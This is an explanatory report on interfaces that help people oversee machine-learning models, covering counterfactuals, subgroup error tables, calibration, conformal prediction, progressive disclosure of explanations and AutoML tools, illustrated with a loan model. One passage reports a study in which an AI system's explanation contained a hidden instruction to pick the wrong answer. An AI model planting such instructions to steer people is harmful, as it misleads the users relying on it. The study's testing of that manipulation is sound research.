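### Asking what would change the answer

A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have led to a different result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed them as a way to inform people about automated decisions without describing the model's internal logic. The refused applicant could be told, "If your income had been £44,000, you would have been offered the loan." The score would then be 4.4 − 2.4 − 2 = 0, which is on the decision boundary. Reducing the debt to 10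 would also have been enough, as would an income of 42 with a debt of 11.

Wachter and colleagues wanted the change to be as small as possible, but which change is smallest depends on how it is measured. Cutting the debt by £2,000 is a smaller change in pounds than earning £4,000 more, but a larger one in percentage terms (17 percent against 10 percent). The What-If Tool finds the most similar real person in the dataset who got the other answer, dividing each numerical difference by that input's standard deviation. By that measure, the income change is smaller if the standard deviation of incomes is more than twice that of debts. Wachter and colleagues recognised the difficulty and suggested showing several different counterfactuals.

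A counterfactual also depends on everything else staying the same. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) consider a model that uses income and length of employment. An applicant who changes jobs to earn more resets their length of employment to zero, and may be refused again despite following the advice. An applicant who waits for a raise gains on both inputs, and may need a smaller increase in income than the explanation stated.

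Barocas and colleagues note that official guidance on US credit law suggests a different way to find the reasons for a refusal. It compares the applicant with average applicants, or with those who only just passed, instead of measuring the distance to the boundary. The two methods can give very different answers. In the loan example, low income is the main reason for the refusal when the applicant is compared with the average applicant, but repaying a modest amount of debt would have reversed the decision.

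Counterfactuals also help an overseer understand approvals. *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) uses them to show successful applicants by how much they passed. Someone with an income of 60 and a debt of 10 scores 2, and could lose 20 in income before the decision changed. Wachter and colleagues caution that a counterfactual describes only how the model decides. If a model scored Capricorns higher, its counterfactuals would accurately show that star sign affects its decisions, even if star sign has no bearing on repayment.

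What-if controls let people type in a new value or move a slider and see how the model's output changes. In one of Wexler and colleagues' examples, a model estimates the chance that a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Raising one person's capital gains from 3,411 to 20,000 moved the estimate from 0.336 to 0.991. The controls are easy to use, but most change one input while keeping the rest fixed, so they can produce combinations of values that no real person could have.

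*Outcome-Explorer* (Hoque and Mueller, 2021) shows lay users a model as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Every input has two dials so that a user can compare two cases. When a user turns a dial, the inputs further along the arrows change as well. If the user has fixed one of those inputs at a value, the arrows leading into it blur to show that its causes no longer affect it. In a trial with 18 people who had no machine-learning expertise, users of the diagram made 3.00 adjustments on average to inputs that could not affect the result, compared with 5.68 for users of SHAP charts. However, users of the diagram needed about as many adjustments overall and trusted the model no more.

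The full interface also has a "realism meter", which the trial left out. The meter sorts past cases into clusters and rates the user's invented case from "Rare" to "Common". The idea is good, but the published formula calculates the probability that a case belongs to one cluster rather than another, so a case far from all of them can still count as "Common" if one cluster is much nearer than the rest. A bigger limitation is that Outcome-Explorer makes its predictions with the diagram itself, so nobody could simply attach the interface to whatever model an AutoML search had produced. A specialist also has to check the diagram's arrows, and Hoque and Mueller kept the number of inputs to around seven.

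### Maps of the boundary

When a model has only two inputs, its decision boundary is easy to map exactly. Income goes along the bottom, debt up the side, and a straight line through (40, 10) and (44, 12) separates approvals from refusals. The refused applicant is a dot just above the line.

With 20 inputs, the software must first reduce the data to two dimensions. *ShapDBM* (Watkin, Archambault and Telea, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A projection method places every case on a flat surface, keeping similar cases together as far as possible. A second program learns to convert any point on the surface into an invented case with all 20 inputs. The software then runs the model on the invented case for each pixel and colours the pixel according to the result.

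The finished picture shows only one curved surface through a 20-dimensional space, and flattening can separate neighbouring points. Watkin and colleagues tested the procedure on a model that read house numbers in photographs with 95.3 percent accuracy. On the ordinary map, only 25.3 percent of the images landed in a zone that matched the model's own answer. The map was a scatter of tiny patches, and a viewer would have concluded that a good model was broken.

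Their own method, which arranges the cases by their SHAP values, raised the figure to 85.4 percent, but it took about 21 hours to compute and scored lower than the ordinary map on two other sets of images. A spreadsheet with a few columns should be easier to flatten into a map than photographs, but a non-expert cannot tell a faithful map from a misleading one unless the interface shows, next to the map, how closely it matches the model.

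### Counting the errors

Of these displays, only permutation importance uses information about whether people repaid their loans. Suppose the lender looks for errors among 1,000 past applicants whose records were not used to build the model, 900 in group A and 100 in group B. All of them must have received loans, since nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The test may therefore be a poor guide to the model's errors on the kind of applicant the lender used to refuse.

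| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Repaid, and the model approves | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Repaid, but the model refuses | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Defaulted, but the model approves | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Defaulted, and the model refuses | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 74% | 92% |
| 95% range | 92–96% | 65–83% | 90–94% |

The four middle rows of the last column are a confusion matrix written as counts. They separate the 50 good borrowers the lender would lose from the 30 bad loans it would make. A confusion matrix is usually laid out as a two-by-two grid, which lay people struggle with. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) describes a study by Shen and colleagues, who interviewed seven people, surveyed 102, and tried four redesigns. A flow chart and a bar chart worked best. *Keeping Designers in the Loop* (2019)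 offered non-technical users plain sentences as an alternative to the grid. For the lender, one such sentence might be, "Out of 1,000 applicants, the model would refuse 50 who would have repaid."

A subgroup table adds the columns for A and B, which show that the model performs much worse for group B. The model makes 54 errors in group A and 26 in group B. It refuses 20 of the 70 good borrowers in group B, or 29 percent, compared with 4 percent in group A. The overall figure of 92 percent obscures this difference because nine in ten applicants belong to group A.

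With only 100 people in group B, luck could have moved the figure of 74 percent quite a long way. A 95 percent range shows how far. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ people, the simplest version is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which gives 65 to 83 percent for group B. Even the top of that range is well below group A's, so the gap is very unlikely to be luck. Had group B contained 20 people with 5 errors, the range would have run from 56 to 94 percent, and the table would have settled nothing. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) warns that group figures without this kind of information can mislead. A more recent toolkit, *meval* (2025), attaches a range to every figure, using a formula that copes better with small groups, and lets the user set a minimum group size.

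When a report sets a minimum group size, nobody sees the error rates of groups below it. According to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), analysts tend to leave out very small groups or merge them into a catch-all such as "other". The paper proposes a method that uses information from other groups to make usable estimates for groups of fewer than 25. For a non-expert, a row that reads "too few cases to tell" would at least be better than leaving the group out.

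A subgroup table is also limited to groups that somebody has recorded. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, then looked for unrecorded groups by having software sort the test images into 15 clusters. Accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by labels such as age, sex and the angle of the X-ray, but from 0.61 to 0.92 across the clusters.

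This is weaker evidence of hidden groups than it seems, because the clustering used the model's own predictions and the worst cluster consisted almost entirely of images the model had flagged. Its accuracy of 0.61 is roughly the share of those flags that were right, which a confusion matrix would also show. Without the three clusters that Bissoto and colleagues describe as marked by positive predictions, accuracy ranges from 0.83 to 0.92, no wider a range than for the labelled groups. Several cluster descriptions also include the word "unknown", and an overseer can do little with a warning that the model fails on a group nobody can name. Still, a hospital or a lender could ask a subject expert what the cases in such a cluster have in common.

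### Showing when the model is unsure

The refused applicant had a predicted repayment probability of 0.40. A calibration chart shows whether such predictions match how often applicants actually repay. The software sorts the test applicants into bins, often ten, by predicted probability and plots the share in each bin who repaid. If 50 applicants had predictions near 0.40 and 20 of them repaid, the point for that bin lies on the diagonal that marks perfect calibration.

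A calibration chart can look perfect while the model is badly wrong about everyone in a bin. Suppose the model gives each of 50 applicants in a bin a 40 percent chance of repaying. Of the 25 in group A, 5 repaid, and of the 25 in group B, 15 did. The true rates are 20 and 60 percent, but the errors cancel out and the chart shows 40. *Calibrate* (2022) reports that such cancellation is common in practice, and that a small change in the number of bins can alter the chart drastically. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) offers a method that avoids choosing bins. Charts can also mislead when some bins contain few cases, as *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes, so each point should come with a count. One sentence about the case on screen, such as "Of 50 past applicants with a prediction like this one, 20 repaid," may help a non-expert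 more than the whole chart.

No such sentence is possible for an applicant unlike anyone in the data. Someone with an income of 900 and a debt of 300 scores 28, which gives a repayment probability of more than 99.99 percent, even if the lender has never dealt with anyone similar. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes overconfident predictions on unfamiliar inputs. A warning display measures how far a new case is from the training data and flags any case beyond a set limit. It can catch this applicant, but it would miss the effect of the new housing benefit rule, which changes how tenants behave without changing their rows in the data.

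An interface can also withhold the prediction. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a version that does this when the model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, leaving the person to decide without help. If the lender withheld every prediction between 0.35 and 0.65, a loan officer would decide the refused applicant's case unaided.

Abstention can raise overall accuracy and still make things worse for some people. Suppose the loan model abstains on 100 of the 1,000 test applicants. Of these, 80 are in group A, where it would have been wrong about 34, and 20 are in group B, where it would have been wrong about only 4. Overall accuracy on the remaining cases rises from 92 to 95 percent, but accuracy for group B falls from 74 to 72.5 percent, because the model is confident in most of its mistakes about that group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that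 abstention could widen the gaps between groups on five image and text datasets and lower accuracy for some groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* adds that uncertainty tends to be higher for under-represented groups, so their members may also get predictions less often.

Conformal prediction is a more principled way to decide when a model should not give a single answer. It replaces the model's answer with a set of possible answers, or a range if the answer is a number, and guarantees how often the set or range will contain the correct answer. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) explains the common "split" version, which measures the model's errors on cases that were not used to train it.

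The lender might set aside another 99 past applicants and give each a surprise score, equal to 1 minus the probability the model gave to what actually happened. An applicant who repaid after the model gave repayment a probability of 0.80 scores 0.20. The lender sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th, which might be 0.65. The set for a new applicant then contains every outcome with a probability of at least 0.35. The refused applicant, at 0.40 for repayment and 0.60 for default, gets both outcomes, which amounts to "cannot tell". An applicant at 0.80 for repayment gets only "will repay".

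The guarantee, as stated in *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026), is

$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(Y_{n+1} \in \mathscr{C}(X_{n+1})\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $\mathscr{C}$ is the set, $Y_{n+1}$ is the new applicant's true outcome, and $\alpha$ is the permitted rate of misses, here 10 percent. It holds for any model, however bad, as long as the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely.

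The promise "right at least 90 percent of the time" is easy to misread. A set that contains both outcomes is always right, so all the misses are among people who get a single answer. If 300 of 1,000 new applicants get both outcomes and there are 100 misses, only 600 of the 700 single answers, or 86 percent, are right.

The 90 percent guarantee is also an average over everyone. Coverage, the share of sets that contain the truth, could be 92 percent in group A and 72 percent in group B and still be 90 percent overall. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) states that the guarantee does not extend to subgroups. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) cites proofs that, without assumptions about the data, no useful guarantee is possible for each individual applicant either.

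Distribution shift removes the guarantee. *CLEAR* (2025) points out that a change in the mix of applicants can be enough to do this, even if each kind of applicant behaves as before. If group B grew from a tenth of applicants to half, the lender's coverage would fall from 90 to 82 percent.

The losses can be far larger. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on data from before February 2020, calibrated them for 90 percent coverage on data from the next six months, and tested them on later data from the pandemic. Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another. Three standard shift detectors flagged a shift on all eight tasks, but the strength of the alarm was almost unrelated to the loss of coverage. An overseer who had seen a few harmless alarms might well have ignored the alarm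 for a task with a large loss.

Lee found a better clue in the SHAP values. In three of the tasks, the most important input accounted for less than 30 percent of the total importance, and coverage fell by 8.5 to 11.3 points. In the other five, it accounted for more than 40 percent, and coverage fell by over 70 points in three, by 18.5 in one and by almost nothing in one. The pattern was strong for gradient-boosted trees, a common family of models, but weak for random forests and neural networks. A high share for the top input is therefore a reason to ask what would happen if that input changed, but it is too crude a measure to judge the model by.

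### Reasoning and error

Changing the recorded outcomes in the test data shows whether a display describes a model's reasoning or its mistakes. If a clerk had recorded every outcome in the lender's test file the wrong way round, swapping "repaid" and "defaulted", correcting the file would lower the loan model's accuracy from 92 percent to 8. The confusion matrix, subgroup table and calibration chart would change, but the SHAP values, partial dependence plot, counterfactuals and boundary map would stay the same because they describe only the model's rule.

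Permutation importance would change because it counts errors, but it measures how much the model relies on each input and does not show which applicants the model gets wrong. Conformal sets would also change, since the lender needs true outcomes to calibrate them. Warnings for unfamiliar inputs and abstention at a fixed probability would stay the same. They show where the model has little data or little confidence, but a model can also be wrong where it has plenty of both.

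An overseer deciding whether to use the loan model should therefore look at the errors first. The subgroup table leads to the 20 good borrowers in group B whom the model would refuse, and their SHAP values may suggest why. If debt lowered nearly all of their scores, someone who knows group B might recognise that much of it is student debt, which falls due only when they can afford it. The lender could then count student debt separately and test the new model on group B again.

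## Does revealing explanations in steps work better than showing everything?

An interface can present displays like these all at once or one at a time. The lender's software could put the probability, the SHAP values and the subgroup table on one screen, or show only the probability until the user clicks a button to see the rest. Aaron Springer and Steve Whittaker of the University of California, Santa Cruz, who built a program that estimates people's moods from their writing, made an influential argument for the second design.

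### One gauge or every word

For *Progressive Disclosure: Designing for Effective Transparency* (2018), Springer and Whittaker asked people to write at least 100 words about an emotional experience from the past week. A program called the E-meter rated how positive the text was as they typed. It had learned weights for 600 words from 6,249 diary entries whose writers had rated their own moods. It combined the weights of the words it recognised, regardless of context. Its ratings were off by about 16 points on average on a scale of 0 to 100.

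The E-meter came in two versions that used the same model. One showed only a gauge, which filled up and turned green for positive writing and emptied and turned red for negative writing. The other showed the same gauge and also coloured each word according to its weight.

In Study 1, 100 people tried both versions, half starting with each. Springer and Whittaker excluded 26 because of their answers to open-ended questions, which left 74. Before using either version, people watched animations of both and rated how accurate they expected each to be, giving the coloured words 4.57 on average and the gauge 4.24. The printed t and p values for this difference do not match, so the averages are a safer guide. After using both, 37 people preferred the coloured words and 37 the gauge alone. They trusted the two equally. Thirteen people complained that the colours were distracting, although a standard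 workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions.

About nine of the 37 participants who preferred the gauge (24 percent) said they liked it because it took the context of their writing into account. The gauge ignored context, and the coloured version would have shown them that. Nine is a small number, but they volunteered this belief, so others may have shared it. Another participant chose the gauge because the coloured version had marked "isolated", the most negative thought in the text, as unimportant. That was a fault in the model, which the gauge hid but did not fix.

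### Detail on request

Study 2 was a set of interviews with 12 students, who thought aloud as they wrote. Six saw the coloured words from the start. The other six saw only the gauge until they had finished, then pressed a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" to reveal the colours.

Only half of the students who started with the gauge worked out roughly how the E-meter operated. One wondered whether it was reacting to tone of voice. The colours cleared up some confusion. A student who had called the meter inaccurate realised that it had rated "my best friend getting arrested" as partly positive because of the words "my best friend". Another had assumed that the meter compared the numbers of positive and negative words, and became less sure after seeing the colours: "I had a solid theory before, but it's falling apart". A third had a similar theory but eventually concluded that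 a single word such as "upset" could outweigh several mildly positive ones.

The colours also caused false alarms. The model gave "I" a slightly negative weight, which several students took for a mistake, but other research has linked frequent use of "I" to depression and low mood. A non-expert inspecting a model may therefore find a real fault, such as its failure to account for context, or object to something that is correct.

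### When the rating is a surprise

Springer and Whittaker reported a larger test in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018). Each of 41 people used only one version of the E-meter. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how positive their writing was, how positive the E-meter had rated it, and how accurate the E-meter was. The gap between the first two ratings measures how much the E-meter surprised them and, because people usually know how they felt, roughly how wrong it was.

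The researchers fitted this equation to the answers:

$$\text{perceived accuracy} = 6.991 - 1.736\,g - 1.406\,w + 1.057\,g\,w$$

where $g$ is the gap and $w$ is 1 for people who saw the coloured words and 0 for the others. It gives the following average ratings.

| Gap between the person's rating and the E-meter's | Gauge only | Coloured words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
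| 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

Springer and Whittaker concluded that detail reassures people who are surprised by a rating and unsettles people who agree with it. People who saw only the gauge marked the E-meter down sharply when it was wrong, with a correlation of −0.90 between the gap and perceived accuracy. Among those who saw the colours, the correlation was only −0.18, too weak to distinguish from zero in such a small group. This is worrying for an overseer because the colours made people more forgiving of wrong ratings and more critical of right ones.

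Some of the extra criticism was deserved. One participant wrote "I was not thrilled" and saw "thrilled" counted as very positive. Even if the overall rating is right, someone who notices this has learned how the model is likely to fail on another text. The forgiveness is harder to justify, as when the same participant thought the E-meter "did a good job on the whole" despite its mistakes with individual words.

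In *What Are You Hiding?* (2018), which describes the same experiment, Springer and Whittaker proposed "selective transparency". The software would show an explanation only when it detected that a rating had surprised the user.

Springer's doctoral dissertation, *Accurate, Fair, and Explainable* (2019), describes another experiment, which measured how long people look at detail. The pair's 2020 journal article on progressive disclosure includes this experiment and the one with 41 people. The E-meter interrupted 53 people three times during each of two writing tasks and showed the coloured words until they chose to continue. Each extra point of surprise, on a scale from 0 to 3, went with about 7 percent more viewing time, so the most surprised people looked for about 23 percent longer than those who were not surprised at all. People also looked for much longer the first time than they did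 later.

By the end, 52 of the 53 understood that the E-meter rated individual words. Everyone in this experiment had to see the colours, so it is better evidence for showing everyone some detail early than for waiting until they ask. Springer recommended giving explanations both when users start using a system and when something surprises them.

### The proposed layers

Progressive disclosure was already an old idea in office software. An exchange with a student in Study 2 suggested using it for explanations. The student pressed the button, saw the coloured words, and asked to press it again, wanting "bullet points to tell me why it works the way it does". Springer and Whittaker therefore proposed that each press should reveal a little more. The first five layers below come from their plan for the E-meter, and the sixth from a similar plan for a medical model. The right-hand column applies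 the layers to the housing model.

| Layer | What it shows | For a tenant the housing model flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Score | The overall result | "Likely to fall behind" |
| 2. One-sentence reason | How the software reached it, in plain words | "Based on rent, income and length of tenancy" |
| 3. Main factors | The few inputs that mattered most | High rent relative to income |
| 4. All factors | The remaining contributions | A SHAP value for every column |
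| 5. Data and model | How the data was collected and what kind of model it is | 5,000 past tenancies and a description of the model |
| 6. What-if tool | The effect of changing an input | The prediction if the tenant's income rose |

A housing adviser could open all six layers without learning that the model misses 90 of every 200 tenants who fall behind. The layers explain how the model reaches its answers, and none is required to show how often those answers are wrong. Springer and Whittaker did not ask for error rates, though the fifth layer could include them. Their medical plan comes closer to showing errors, because it presents similar patients and their outcomes before the what-if tool. If it also included the model's predictions for those patients, a doctor could see where the model had been wrong.

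Springer and Whittaker did not compare this sequence with a single screen showing the same information. Study 1 compared less detail with more, and Study 2 was too small to compare outcomes. Progressive disclosure was a reasonable design proposal based on what people had found confusing, but *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments with users, lists their work as a finding that people can benefit from it.

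### Should the first layer hide errors?

The first layer is the most controversial part of the proposal. Springer and Whittaker suggest that people may benefit from "initially simplified feedback that hides potential system errors" while they get a rough idea of how the software works. They hoped that revealing detail gradually would make people more willing to accept such systems. But an overseer sometimes has to reject a system, so a design that makes acceptance more likely may be bad for oversight.

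The best defence of Springer and Whittaker's advice is that much of the detail it hides can look wrong without making the model's output wrong. One miscoloured word may hardly change the gauge reading, and the word "I" was coloured correctly. An arrears officer who sees 20 SHAP values may similarly focus on one that looks odd and reject a sound prediction. They were also working with a mood meter, where mistakes did little harm, and they kept the detail available to anyone who wanted it. Springer later wrote that doctors, for example, may need displays that lead them to question a prediction. The dissertation distinguishes explanations that persuade from those that let people audit a system, and notes that persuasion "may involve hiding information that could induce doubt".

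The best reply is that putting an explanation behind a button helps only people who have a reason to press it. The nine or so people who thought the gauge understood context were happy with it, and nothing on the screen would have made them suspicious. The E-meter's users also had the unusual advantage of knowing their own moods, so they could recognise a wrong rating unaided. A head of service does not know which of 1,000 tenants will miss rent, and may have no other way to discover the model's errors if the first screen hides them.

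The case for showing information upfront is stronger for an overseer, but it does not require putting everything on the first screen. Hiding the coloured words removed both information about how the model worked and signs that it was making mistakes. An interface can separate the two. The housing model's 90 missed tenants belong next to its accuracy figure, and the SHAP values can stay hidden until someone asks for them.

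Selective transparency would make the problem worse, because a wrong prediction that looks plausible doesn't surprise users. Springer suggests explaining only predictions close to the decision boundary, as a practical substitute for detecting surprise. The lender's software would then explain why the applicant with a 40 percent chance of repaying was refused, but not the confident mistakes that make up most of the loan model's errors in group B.

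### A direct comparison

Few experiments have compared explaining in steps with explaining everything at once. Researchers have compared sequential and combined explanations in DashAI, an AutoML tool, and Cohen and colleagues tested a staged reveal in 2026. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) separates the amount of detail from how it is delivered, which the E-meter experiments had mixed together.

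In this experiment, 32 people received information about the data behind a tool that recommends property. Each person saw either a summary or a detailed version, presented either all at once or in steps. They then rated their mental workload and wrote a critique of the tool, which the researcher scored for accuracy, specificity and whether it identified problems with the data.

People who got the detailed version in steps wrote the best critiques, and their workload was about the same as for people who read a summary. The detailed version did not consistently beat the summaries when people saw it all at once. Dividing a summary into steps made little difference, presumably because summaries are already short. People felt most comfortable with summaries, but this did not improve their critiques.

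The result supports using progressive disclosure to get people through more information, which is a different aim from keeping them from seeing errors. The study needs repeating with more people, because each group had only about eight. The participants also had a reason to keep reading, since reviewing the explanation was their task, whereas a manager with 20 other things to approve might stop at the first step. Someone who writes a good critique of a tool's data may still fail to notice when one of its predictions is wrong.

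### Who opens the deeper layers

Revealing an explanation in steps works only if people open the later steps. *Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2019) reports how often students did so in a program that teaches an algorithm. The program gave hints to students who seemed to be learning poorly, and a button next to each hint opened a six-page explanation. Three pages gave reasons for the hint, and three more, further down, described the calculations.

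Of the 30 students who had this button and received a hint, 24 used it at least once. Those 24 opened an explanation for three quarters of their hints on average. That rate is high, but the researchers had shown everyone how to use the button, and students received only two or three hints each on average. They might have lost interest if they had received 50. The 24 looked at explanations for an average of 38.5 seconds per hint, as measured by an eye tracker, but individual averages ranged from less than a second to 140 seconds.

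Students seldom went far into the explanations. The first two pages received about two thirds of all visits, and the third received most of the rest. Nobody opened the deepest page, which explained how the program had ranked its hints. People also made little use of the Advanced tab in CoAutoML, an AutoML tool. Among the students, those who scored higher on "need for cognition", a measure of how much people like effortful thinking, spent longer on the explanations. Whether anyone finds a fault in a deep layer may therefore depend on which employee is on duty.

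The 24 students who opened explanations trusted the hints more and found them more helpful than the 17 students who had no explanations. They did not learn measurably more, gaining 49 percent of the possible improvement on a test, compared with 45 percent for the students without explanations. Even the difference in trust is uncertain, because Conati and colleagues left out the six students who never opened an explanation. Three of those six had not wanted the hints at all, so excluding them probably made the explanations look better.

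People are also less likely to open an explanation when they already agree with the software. Springer interviewed 17 university advisors who were trying out a commercial program that rates how much support each student needs. Most had no technical background. They were eager to open the explanation when a rating surprised them, but the interviewer often had to prompt them when the rating matched their own view.

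One advisor agreed with a student's "moderate" rating, then saw in the explanation that the program had recorded a first-term grade average of 3.3. The advisor thought the real figure might be 1.8. The program may have included grades from another college, but the discrepancy was worth checking. An advisor who opened explanations only for surprising ratings would have missed it.

Putting the explanation on the main screen does not guarantee that people will read it either. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out, first on their own and again after seeing an AI system's suggestion. Some saw only the suggestion, while others also saw an explanation as highlighted data, a bar chart or text. The analysis covered 283 people.

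In 44.8 percent of cases, people spent less than five seconds on this step. They took about half as long when the suggestion matched their first choice as when it did not. In the study's second round, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87 percent of those tested did not follow it. That figure probably overstates how many people missed the instruction, because it appeared in the easiest case, where everyone had already chosen correctly and the AI agreed. Some people may have read it and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong.

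More time did not reliably lead to better judgment. People switched to the AI's answer 34 percent of the time when their first choice was right and the AI was wrong, and 48 percent of the time when the reverse was true. They took about four times as long over text explanations as over suggestions with no explanation. Yet people with no experience of AI who read the text switched 73 percent of the time when the AI was wrong and 77 percent when it was right. They read the explanations and were persuaded by them almost regardless of whether the AI was correct. The number of people who open a layer, or the time they spend on it, is therefore poor evidence of oversight.

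### Letting the software open a layer

If people do not open explanations when they should, the software can open them. *Less or More* (Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a simulated smartwatch. The 44 participants watched short videos of everyday activities and imagined being the person filming. After each video, a language model recommended an action on the watch, such as opening an app, and participants accepted or dismissed it.

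The researchers compared four designs: no explanation, a paragraph of text, a short structured explanation that was always visible, and an adaptive version of the structured explanation. The adaptive version appeared automatically when the software had low confidence in its recommendation. Otherwise, people had to press a button to see it.

People accepted about 6 percentage points more recommendations when the structured explanation was always visible than when it was adaptive. They also rated their satisfaction with the recommendations 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale. Their trust and self-rated understanding did not differ significantly between the two designs. In interviews, 30 of the 44 people disliked the extra effort the adaptive version required, although 15 described that version as quick and easy.

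These results favour the always-visible explanation for a company that sells smartwatches, but an overseer benefits from more acceptance only if the extra recommendations people accept are good ones, which the experiment did not measure. Adaptive display has one clear advantage over a button because it explains uncertain predictions whether or not the user is curious, but it does not help with predictions that are confident and wrong.

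Designers still recommend layered explanations despite the thin evidence. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) recommends them for people who are tired or short of time, with core information first and more detail on request. The advice is based on comments from users and AI experts and on observations of users, not on a comparison between layered and unlayered displays. Experts complained of explanations with "30 plots slapped down", and two users preferred guidance to seeing everything at once. During the observations, users often skipped long texts and read only the first sentence. If tired overseers read this way, the first sentence about the housing model should be something like "This model misses 45 of every 100 tenants who fall behind."

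## How do automated model-building tools layer what they show, and how did users fare?

Some AutoML tools already have layers like these. Developers designed many of the early ones for data scientists and tested them on people who knew what a hyperparameter was. Some newer tools are for beginners, so their tests come closer to the arrears officer's situation, but those tests measured how easily people could build a model and how they felt about it, not whether they would stop a bad one.

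### Tools for people who know machine learning

*ATMSeer* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2019) presents a program of the same name that shows what an AutoML search has tried. The program's default layer shows the best score so far, the number of models tried, a list of the top models, and a small chart for each algorithm of its models' scores. Clicking on an algorithm opens a second layer, which groups that algorithm's models by their non-numerical settings. A third layer plots the models' scores against each numerical setting. The second and third layers are for advanced users and appear only on request.

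Thirteen graduate students tested the program. All had experience in machine learning or data science, but none had used AutoML. They first chose a model for a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, then each answered eight factual questions about a completed search. They got 99 of the 104 answers right, and four of the five they missed were about the third and deepest layer. With a researcher watching, all 13 clicked on something in the first layer and ten in the second, but only seven in the third.

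Eleven of the 13 participants said they were confident in the model they had chosen, but the study did not test whether their confidence was justified. The factual questions, such as which algorithm had scored best, tested only whether people could read the charts. The study also had no comparison group, because Wang and colleagues thought it would be unfair to compare ATMSeer with a basic version that gave too little information for an informed decision. That may be true, but without a comparison we can't tell how much the layers helped.

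Two AutoML experts also tried the program. One used the default layer to narrow a search to a single algorithm, then used the deepest layer to narrow it to a small range of one setting, and found a model with an F1 score of 0.922 (F1 combines precision with the share of positive cases found, and 1 is perfect). None of 20 searches without human help, each covering 250 models, reached 0.92. However, this result comes from one expert working on one artificial dataset. The score also came from the same cross-validation that guided the search, so some of the improvement may have been luck.

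The layered display also helped the experts find a fault in the AutoML software. The software had tried neural networks far more often than another algorithm with a similar best score, because it gave more attempts to algorithms with more combinations of non-numerical settings. However, the expert who worked out the cause had co-written the AutoML framework. An arrears officer seeing the same charts would not have known how often the software should try a neural network.

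All three layers of ATMSeer describe the search, so they show which algorithm scored best on the loan data but not which applicants it got wrong. *AutoAIViz* (2020), which ten data scientists evaluated, also focuses on the search. It draws each candidate pipeline as a line crossing one axis for each step, and users can expand a step to see its settings. *Model LineUpper* (2021), which 14 data scientists tried, is more useful for oversight because it also lets people compare candidates by their kinds of error, the inputs they rely on and their predictions for single cases.

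Zöller and colleagues tested their tool, XAutoML, which explains both the search and the finished pipelines. They tested it on a broader group, the same mix of domain experts, data scientists and AutoML researchers who had sorted the cards.

*Visus* (2019) was an early tool that led people through the whole model-building process one step at a time. Domain experts with little knowledge of machine learning tried it and were satisfied with the overall design, but its developers concluded that more research was needed to bridge the gap between machine-learning concepts and users like these.

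### VisAutoML

Danial's doctoral thesis, *Bridging the Automated Machine Learning Transparency and Usability Gap for Non-Experts* (2024), describes two versions of a tool called VisAutoML. The first takes the user through separate screens for importing the data, reviewing it, building a model and reviewing the result. The thesis's abstract lists progressive disclosure of explanation charts among the tool's design principles. In version 2.0, the charts are on a five-tab page that the user reaches after building the model.

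In the main comparison, 82 computer science and finance students in Malaysia built models with VisAutoML 1.0 or with H2O AutoML, an established tool, and then filled in the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire scored out of 100. VisAutoML scored 61.5 and H2O AutoML 38.5. Students liked VisAutoML's tutorials and drag-and-drop controls, and found H2O AutoML's many buttons and options overwhelming. In separate interviews, one person said of H2O AutoML's output, "I didn't understand any of it, as the numbers didn't make sense to me."

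This large difference matters for oversight because someone who can't understand a tool's output can't use it to judge a model. The reason VisAutoML did better is less clear. According to the thesis's methods chapter, the VisAutoML group used both tools, while the other group used only H2O AutoML. If so, the first group had more practice and could compare VisAutoML with a more confusing tool.

The students also took a quiz on data preparation and algorithms before and after using the tools.

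| Group | Correct before | Correct after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisAutoML | 56.3% | 77.24% | 20.94 points |
| H2O AutoML | 42.48% | 59.15% | 16.67 points |

The 20.94 percent figure in the thesis's abstract is how much the VisAutoML group improved on its own earlier score. The abstract gives it straight after the usability comparison, so a reader could easily mistake it for VisAutoML's lead over H2O AutoML. The H2O AutoML group's gain was only about 4 percentage points smaller.

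Even those 4 points may not be due to the tool. Despite random assignment, the VisAutoML group knew significantly more at the start, and may have learned faster for the same reason. The thesis reports a statistical test of the scores after the session, but the printed results are identical to those for the scores before it, so at least one set is probably a copying mistake. Even a correctly reported test of final scores would not show whether one group had gained more than the other.

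The quiz is also a poor measure of how well someone can oversee a model. A head of service could learn what data preparation involves and still not know that the housing model misses 90 tenants.

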